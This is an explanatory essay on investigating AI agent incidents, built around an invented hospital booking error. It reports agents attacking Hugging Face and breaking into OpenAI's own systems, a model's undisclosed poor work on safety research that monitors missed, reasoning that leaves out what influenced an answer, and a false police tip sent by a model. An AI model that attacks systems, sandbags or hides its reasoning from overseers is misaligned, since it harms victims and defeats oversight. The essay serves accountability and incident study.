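| No instruction about extra days | 17 of 50 |
| No earlier messages | 19 of 50 |
| An unrelated sentence reworded | 20 of 50 |

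With the original text, the model makes the error 36% of the time, so a single rerun would probably not have reproduced it, making it look as if nothing was wrong. The last row is a control. Xu and Gao took the same precaution, rewording a different step to check that rewording by itself did not change the result.

The notice is clearly the main suspect. If the new wording never causes an error that the old wording would have avoided, the share of the original errors that it would have prevented is

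(0.36 − 0.02) / 0.36 = 94%

This is strong evidence, but it cannot prove what happened in the run that went wrong. The results also don't completely rule out the instruction about extra days as a cause, because 18 out of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The new notice both dropped "Week beginning" and added "only", so the investigator has to test these changes separately if the estates office needs to know which wording to avoid.

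If the error had not appeared in any of the 50 runs, its true rate could still have been as high as about 6%, or one misread closure notice in every 17.

### Why a rerun may differ

These counts are useful only if the model and the text are the same as on the night. The developer may have replaced the model without changing the product's name, or withdrawn it. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, that within weeks of the attack the main model involved was no longer available even to its researchers. The data also changes as patients book new appointments and somebody corrects the notice.

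Random sampling is the most familiar reason a model gives different answers to the same prompt. An engineer can turn it off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the highest-scoring token. The answers may still differ because of rounding.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it back to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model's scores come from millions of such sums. To save time, the server processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds the numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher,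 and the model then generates every later token from different text.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, demonstrated the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same until the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

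This made the model slower. In one speed test, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42, or by about 62%. Later in 2025, the developers of SGLang, open-source software for running models, added the same feature and reported an average slowdown of about 34%. vLLM, a similar program, now offers it as an option. Somebody can therefore get identical answers today, but only if they control the server and keep the same model, software and type of chip. The booking vendor sends its requests to another company, so it would have to ask that company to run the test.

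Even an exact repeat of the error would answer only one of the hospital's questions. If the saved text produces the same wrong search again, the investigator knows that his record of the input is complete. He can learn how often a notice like this one misleads the model only from runs that are allowed to vary.

### A recorder built for replay

Some tools store a run in a form that software can replay. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes an open-source recorder that he developed. It saves each run as a folder of files, which the user can seal against undetected changes. It captures what passes between the agent and other systems: according to *NovaFabric* (2026), an earlier paper on the same software, this means model calls, tool calls, and effects on files, networks and approvals. He considers rerunning a hosted model later a new experiment, so the software does not promise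 to reproduce the model's answers. It offers five kinds of replay instead:

| Kind of replay | What the software does | Possible use for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Opens the record without running anything | Compare the notice with the search |
| Exact | Reports whether the recorded settings would allow an exact rerun, but does not perform one | Find out whether repetition is worth attempting |
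| Semantic | Scores how similar recorded answers are in wording | Look for unusual answers |
| Mocked | Runs the agent's program again, with the recorded replies in place of the model and tools | Test a repair to the program |
| Intervention (experimental) | Runs the program again with a changed reply | See what the program does after a different answer from the model |

Mocked replay is probably the most useful after the first day. Suppose the vendor writes a check that compares the search dates with the notice. In a mocked replay, the model's recorded answer still specifies Friday, so the new check blocks the search. The replay then stops with an error because the program no longer follows the record, which is the result the vendor wants. But the replay cannot show how the model would respond to a reworded notice, because the model never runs.

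Seyedkazemi Ardebili openly describes the recorder's limits. By default, the agent carries on if the recorder fails, so the record of the night in question may be incomplete, although the software counts the dropped entries it detects. At the ordinary recording level it keeps only hashes of some tools' results, so nobody can replay those results. It stores the text of model calls at every level, so a hospital would keep patient data whichever level it chose. During a replay the software reports network connections but does not block them, which is a good reason to use a machine with no route to the booking system. His October report presents no new experiments, and the evaluation in the earlier paper predates some of the replay features it describes.

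### What written reasoning can support

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An investigator will naturally read this reasoning first, and it often helps. When Xu and Gao removed the agents' reasoning from one set of traces, three models became 42 to 46 percentage points worse at finding the planted error. The researchers had caused those errors by inserting instructions, so the reasoning may have revealed more than it would after a natural mistake.

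A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Both models are far behind today's, so their rates may not apply to newer ones. But the problem probably persists, since OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's undisclosed poor work on safety research.

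Models are less likely to leave steps out of their written reasoning when they need those steps to reach an answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task was too hard to complete without writing the reasoning down. The reasoning is weaker evidence in the hospital's case, because an agent can copy a date into a search without writing out the steps, whereas it would have to write down much of its plan for a long computer attack.

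Silence in particular proves little. Suppose the investigator thinks there is an even chance that the instruction about extra days influenced the search, and that a model mentions a real influence 25% of the time and never invents one. If the reasoning does not mention the instruction, the probability that it played a part is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%

The investigator learns little if the model's reasoning doesn't mention the instruction. A mention is a good lead, but he still needs the reruns, because models sometimes give reasons that did not affect what they did.

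Written reasoning is better evidence of what a model had noticed. If the agent wrote at 02:14 that the clinic would close "on Monday" and then searched to Friday, it had read the day correctly, and the fault lay in a later step. A plan that matches the tool calls after it is also fairly strong evidence of purpose. But evidence that an action took place has to come from the gateway and the database.

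### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Between 29 July and 16 August 2026, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research tried to reconstruct part of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report is the best public test so far of how much evidence survives a large incident.

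OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. In all, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

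The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them.

To find out what was missing, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the share of that activity they could read was a bit over 90%. The hospital's investigator could similarly pick 100 changes from the booking database and look for each one in the agent's trace.

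The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These entries were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

No one could have read so much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI analysts and checked samples of their work by hand. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The analysts produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

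The investigators also made mistakes. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, meant a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent. Anyone who reconstructs events from records alone can make this kind of mistake, which is a good reason to interview people as well. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The report is easiest to criticise for its scope. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement contained seven questions. It excluded the agents' earlier message boards during training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether its remedies would help. The report can therefore explain much of what the agents did but almost nothing about why OpenAI let them continue.

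In an earlier proposal, METR itself had asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that it thought such an investigation needed:

| Access METR had proposed | Access the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
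| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

The investigators' independence had limits as well. They took no payment apart from the credits, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that their wish not to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

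They write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations, and thank OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period. They are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can study by hand. Both judgements seem fair. The report established facts that outsiders could not otherwise have known, but a company that chooses the questions and supplies the records greatly influences the answers.

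### Who gets to read the records

An investigation like this depends on the company's consent, but the law gives some people a firmer right to records. Once Article 21 of the EU AI Act applies, an authority that gives its reasons will be able to demand a high-risk system's automatic logs from the provider. The GDPR already lets people ask for a copy of their personal data, so a patient could obtain the entries about her own appointment. Neither provision gives a company like Hugging Face a right to the logs, even though it was attacked, because it is neither an authority that regulates OpenAI nor an individual whose personal data OpenAI holds.

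In late 2026, two developers gave outsiders continuing access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would be able to see much of what an employee can. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but it cannot stop METR from publishing. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has agreed on a scope with the company and decides for itself what to publish, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

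Assessors already working inside a company know its systems and staff, which should prevent some misunderstandings. They can also ask for records before the records expire, whereas in July 16 days passed between the end of the period under investigation and the agreement to investigate it. But the arrangements are voluntary, and OpenAI's assessors still work within an agreed scope, the same limitation that most weakened the August report. METR is also on both lists, so much outside scrutiny now depends on one organisation and its relations with the companies it examines.

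A more modest arrangement would be enough for the booking hospital. Its contract could let an investigator of its choice read the full trace, question the vendor's engineers and have the developer rerun the model, without agreeing on a list of questions beforehand. The investigator should be free to report the findings to the hospital, the regulator and the 140 patients, and the vendor should be able to remove only passwords and other customers' data. Otherwise, if the investigator found that the vendor had removed the limit of 40 to clear a backlog, the vendor would have a strong incentive to withhold that finding as a trade secret.

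## Testing whether the arrangements would work

A contract can give the hospital's investigator access to every record, but nobody knows whether he could answer his questions from those records until somebody tries. Nor does anybody know whether staff could meet the four-hour limit for telling patients, or whether the duty manager could actually stop the agent. The hospital can test all three before the next error. It needs a few measures that a clerk could compute and a drill in which some staff plant errors and others try to explain them.

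### Six measures

A clerk could compute five of the six measures after any real incident. The results below are for the 140 cancellations in the invented example, assuming that phone calls from staff reached 49 of the 55 patients who had not replied to the text.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions recorded | Cancellations in the agent's trace / cancellations in the booking database | 140 / 140 = 100% |
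| Share traceable to a responsible person | Cancellations whose chain of permission ends at a named person / all cancellations | 40 / 140 = 29% |
| Time from action to first awareness | 02:16 to 09:00 | 6 hours 44 minutes |
| Time from awareness to notice | 09:00 to 10:00 | 1 hour |
| Share of affected parties reached | Patients who replied or answered the phone / patients affected | 134 / 140 = 96% |
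| Share of planted errors correctly explained from records alone | Correct explanations / errors planted | Needs a drill |

The second result is low because the manager's permission covered only 40 cancellations, and the hospital's record identifies whoever removed that limit only as "vendor".

To calculate the first measure, the hospital needs a total count of actions from a source other than the trace. If it took the total from the trace itself, it would score 100% however many actions were missing.

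Even a log that does record 100% of actions may be of little use if its entries lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures separately how many actions are recorded and how many of the required fields each record retains. A log of every search that omits the dates would score 100% for coverage, but nobody could use it to find the booking error.

Tests also measure how many of an organisation's rules someone could check from the record. Each check can find that the system complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a hospital requires a clerk's approval when a single notice leads to more than 40 cancellations. If the log doesn't identify the notice behind each cancellation, nobody can check this rule, however many events the log contains. The hospital should report these unsettled cases separately, because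 counting them as compliance would reward it for leaving that information out.

None of the ten measures that Nian and colleagues list covers whether the people affected were told anything, so the hospital has to add its own measures for that. It should also keep the two time measures separate, because improving each one requires a different fix. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days. A faster procedure for sending notices would not have shortened those 72 days.

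Average discovery times also make an organisation look better than it is, because they exclude errors that nobody has discovered, which are likely to be the slowest to find. Planted errors avoid this problem because the people who planted them know when each one happened.

### A drill for the booking agent

The drill could run like this:

1. IT staff copy the booking system and fill the copy with invented patients, so that no test can cancel a real appointment.
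2. Two people who will take no part in the investigation choose 20 errors. For each, they write down what will go wrong, who is responsible, and which records should show it.
3. They run the agent for 30 simulated nights, 20 with one error each and ten with none.
4. They leave the records alone for six weeks under the hospital's ordinary deletion schedule.
5. Two investigators receive whatever is left. They work separately and cannot question the agent, the vendor or the people who planted the errors.
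6. Someone compares their explanations with the answers written in step 2.

The test includes ten ordinary nights because people who are told to expect an error tend to find one. The six weeks test whether the evidence lasts as long as a patient might take to complain.

The errors should differ in the records needed to explain them:

| Planted error | Evidence that a correct explanation should cite |
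|---|---|
| The agent treats a one-day closure as a week | The notice as the model received it, and the dates of the search |
| The booking system returns yesterday's list | The tool result, and the database's history of changes |
| A clerk cancels an appointment through the agent's account | A database change with no matching call from the agent |
| Somebody raises the limit on cancellations without approval | The history of settings, and the signed permission |
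| The gateway stops recording for an hour | A gap in the sequence numbers |

For the last of these, the right answer may be that nobody can establish from the records what the agent did in that hour. An investigator who says so should score higher than one who gives a plausible account that the records don't support.

Most of the errors used in testing should produce no error message, since such errors are the most likely to reach patients. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a testing tool that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies. It put five agent configurations through ten tests for each of 12 kinds of fault. The configurations passed an average of 9.2 of the ten tests when the fault was in running the tool, but only 4.75 when the fault was in the data.

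An agent's misreading is harder to plant, because a model can't make a natural mistake on request. The staff could insert a false instruction, but this may leave traces in the agent's wording that make the error too easy to find, as happened in some collections of planted errors. They would do better to rerun the agent on the original notice until it misreads the notice. At the 36% error rate in the investigator's reruns, this would take about three attempts on average.

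Some planted errors never take effect, and the hospital shouldn't count those against the investigators. If the booking system returns yesterday's list but the agent never uses it, there is no error to explain. *SSCBench* (2026), which plants faults in simulated shopping and airline booking tasks, tests an agent with a fault only if the agent first completed the same task without one. Its main results include only runs in which the fault occurred and the agent went on to use the affected information. It reports the remaining runs separately.

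Investigators can also guess the right cause. *DataTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents that diagnose database faults, notes that an agent may name the right cause without opening any of the evidence, so it scores the answer and the supporting evidence separately. The hospital should do the same, especially if its investigators know that the drill contains only five kinds of error.

A larger exercise of this kind suggests that records can be hard to use even when they contain the answer. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-agent systems and planted ten types of fault, such as slow tools, corrupted replies and tasks sent to the wrong agent. They produced 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones, and compared each faulty trace with a clean run of the same task to check that the fault had left evidence. Then they removed the labels and asked AI models to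 diagnose the traces. The best model named the right type of fault in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing. No model got both the type and the location right in more than 22% of cases.

The models almost never recognised a bypassed guardrail, which is a check that let through a request it should have blocked. The trace then records a pass, which looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the rule. The missing limit of 40 would look just as normal to an investigator who had only the booking agent's trace. People who know the hospital's rules should do better than these models, but only if the drill also gives them the signed permissions.

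The notices need a separate drill. The hospital could ask 50 volunteers for their phone numbers, text them invented notices at an unannounced time within the following month, and ring them the next day to ask whether they should come in and, if so, when. It should count how many answer correctly. It could also page the duty manager with an invented alert one night, without warning, and time how long he takes to remove the agent's permission on the copy of the system.

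### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the hospital makes 100 test cancellations and finds every one in the log. The log may still be missing some real ones. If it dropped 3% of cancellations at random, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be

0.97^100 = 4.8%

so a perfect score leaves a true failure rate of about 3% just possible at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3 / *n*.

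| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure makes the claim weaker. One missing entry in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%.

Software can make 3,000 test cancellations on the copied system overnight, enough for the hospital to make a strong claim about whether its log is complete. Explaining errors is slower because people have to do it. The experts who labelled the Who&When failures needed about 27 minutes for each, and at that pace 100 planted errors would take one investigator 45 hours. A drill with only 20 errors would give a rough result, since explaining 16 of them (80%) would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The hospital would need around 200 errors in each of two drills to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to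 90%. A small drill is still worth running, because a single error that nobody can explain may reveal a missing field that the vendor can add the same week.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. The 140 cancellations all came from one task, and if the recorder had failed that night, the hospital would have lost the records of all of them. They are closer to one trial than to 140. The hospital should therefore spread test cancellations over different nights, clinics and types of notice. It also has to repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model or the logging software, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

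### Events that no log contains

Test cancellations show how well the log works during a test. To estimate how many real events are missing, the hospital can compare two logs of the same events. From the size of the overlap, it can estimate how many events are missing from both. Checking a sample from one log against the other, as METR's investigators did with the agents' messages, can't reveal those events.

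Suppose that for one day's changes to appointments, the vendor's log contains 150 events and the hospital's gateway log contains 160. When a clerk matches them, she finds 120 events in both. The gateway log therefore caught 120 of the vendor's 150, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all events, then its 160 entries are 80% of the total:

150 × 160 / 120 = 200

The two logs together contain 150 + 160 − 120 = 190 different events, so about ten appear in neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small, and anywhere from about two to 18 events could plausibly be missing.

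The method depends on the two logs failing independently. Suppose both recorders run on the same server, which goes down for an hour while 50 further changes take place. The logs still contain 150 and 160 events with 120 in common, so the clerk still estimates that ten are missing, when the true number is 60. Neither log could record the changes made during the outage, so the overlap doesn't reflect them. Less obvious links between the logs have a similar effect. If both recorders tend to drop very long messages, the logs will overlap more than independent logs would, and the estimate will again be too low.

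The estimate can also be too high. A backup log that starts only when the main log fails will share almost no events with it, which inflates the estimate. Poor matching also inflates it. If the clerk fails to recognise ten of the 120 shared events because the logs use different appointment numbers, she will estimate 218 events instead of 200.

The hospital can look for shared outages by having a separate machine send a harmless test event every minute. If 60 of these in a row are missing from both logs, the clerk knows which hour both recorders were down. She should leave that hour out of the calculation and count its events from another source, such as the booking database's own history.

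### New York City's hiring law

Few organisations publish tests of their own arrangements, so most of the field evidence comes from outsiders who looked for notices and records. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Every year, they must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias. They must also publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

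For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law, and many may have used no such tool. Some may have sent notices only to people who applied, which the students did not do. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders could not check this, so the researchers could count the employers that had complied but not those that had failed to. They call this situation "null compliance".

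The published audits may also overrepresent good results. They contained 386 impact ratios, which compare the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for the most favoured group. Only nine were below 0.8, a common threshold for suspecting discrimination in American employment law. In a companion study, however, people in the auditing industry reported that many tools fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

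The state comptroller later examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, most of which the city had missed, though some may turn out to be harmless.

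The auditors also tested the city's helpline by calling with questions about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. The city relied on complaints to find violations, so it could easily have mistaken a fault in its phone routing for a lack of violations. The hospital can test its own number for outsiders with as little effort.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since become more active, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans for 71 more staff and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Somebody would have to repeat the comparison to find out whether the department's reviews have become more accurate.

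### What agent makers disclose

Researchers who study AI agents face the same lack of information. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources, had a second person review every entry, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Companies behind only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments.

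| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Shows the user detailed traces of its actions | 10 |
| Offers no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes stable identifying details that websites can verify | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary browser | 6 |

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields about safety. For many of the agents sold to businesses, they could not tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A hospital that buys such an agent should ask for a demonstration of this monitoring before it signs.

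Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave, so an agent's monitoring may be better or worse than its maker describes. They do mark "none found" separately from "none", so readers can tell an undocumented feature from a missing one. The figures are also almost a year old, and products in this market change every few months.

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list compiled by Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI. The list covers 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents (about 14) and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven).

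Manifold benefits if companies worry about rogue agents, and it chose which incidents to include and what counts as full disclosure. Its list contains only public cases, so it omits companies that disclosed nothing and recent incidents that will come out later. The list ran to 30 October, so it could include a September incident only if disclosure took less than two months. Both omissions probably make the median time to disclosure too short.

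The 70 days also cover both discovering an incident and reporting it, and they end with a public statement, so the victim may have heard earlier. Services Australia, for example, heard of the Medicare break-in two weeks before the public did. The low figure for root causes is harder to attribute to Manifold's choices, because it fits other evidence. Ezell and colleagues found that existing incident databases do not systematically record what an investigator needs to find a cause, partly because companies contribute voluntarily and leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

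### Meeting the measure without its purpose

Once an organisation has to meet a measure, its staff may find ways to improve the number without helping anyone. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found biased readings where local politicians could choose the monitors' locations. The hospital's six measures are just as easy to meet without serving patients, so each needs a second check.

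| Measure | How to meet it without its purpose | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions recorded | Log everything in a form that nobody can search | Give a clerk one appointment number and ten minutes to find who cancelled it and why |
| Share traceable to a person | Put one manager's name on every entry | Ask her what she approved and whether she could have stopped it |
| Time to awareness | Count an alert as awareness when it reaches an inbox | Count from the first time a person opens it and acts |
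| Time to notice | Send a vague message quickly, or put off admitting awareness | Ask recipients what they have to do, and start the clock at the first complaint or alert |
| Share reached | Count every text that a phone received | Count replies, and ring a sample of the people who did not reply |
| Share of errors explained | Plant easy errors | Let an outsider choose them, and give no marks for a cause without evidence |

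A proposed New York rule on customer service chatbots would require companies to keep logs of every covered conversation for three years and compile totals each year, according to WilmerHale. The first problem could still arise under this legal duty, because a company could store three years of conversations that nobody is able to search. Compiling the yearly totals would at least force somebody to process the logs, but an inspector would learn more by picking one customer's complaint and asking to see the conversation on the spot.

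The checks can themselves fail if staff know exactly what they will be asked. A clerk who expects to look up appointment 80213 every quarter will have the answer ready. The person running the check should therefore pick the appointment on the morning of the check. They should pick it from the database rather than the log under test, because otherwise an appointment missing from the log could never be chosen.

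The vendor should not choose the planted errors or mark the answers, since it may lose the contract if the score is poor. Hospitals that use the same agent could run each other's drills and share the errors that nobody managed to explain. The bookings manager should not lose her bonus over a bad result, because that would lead to easier planted errors the next year.
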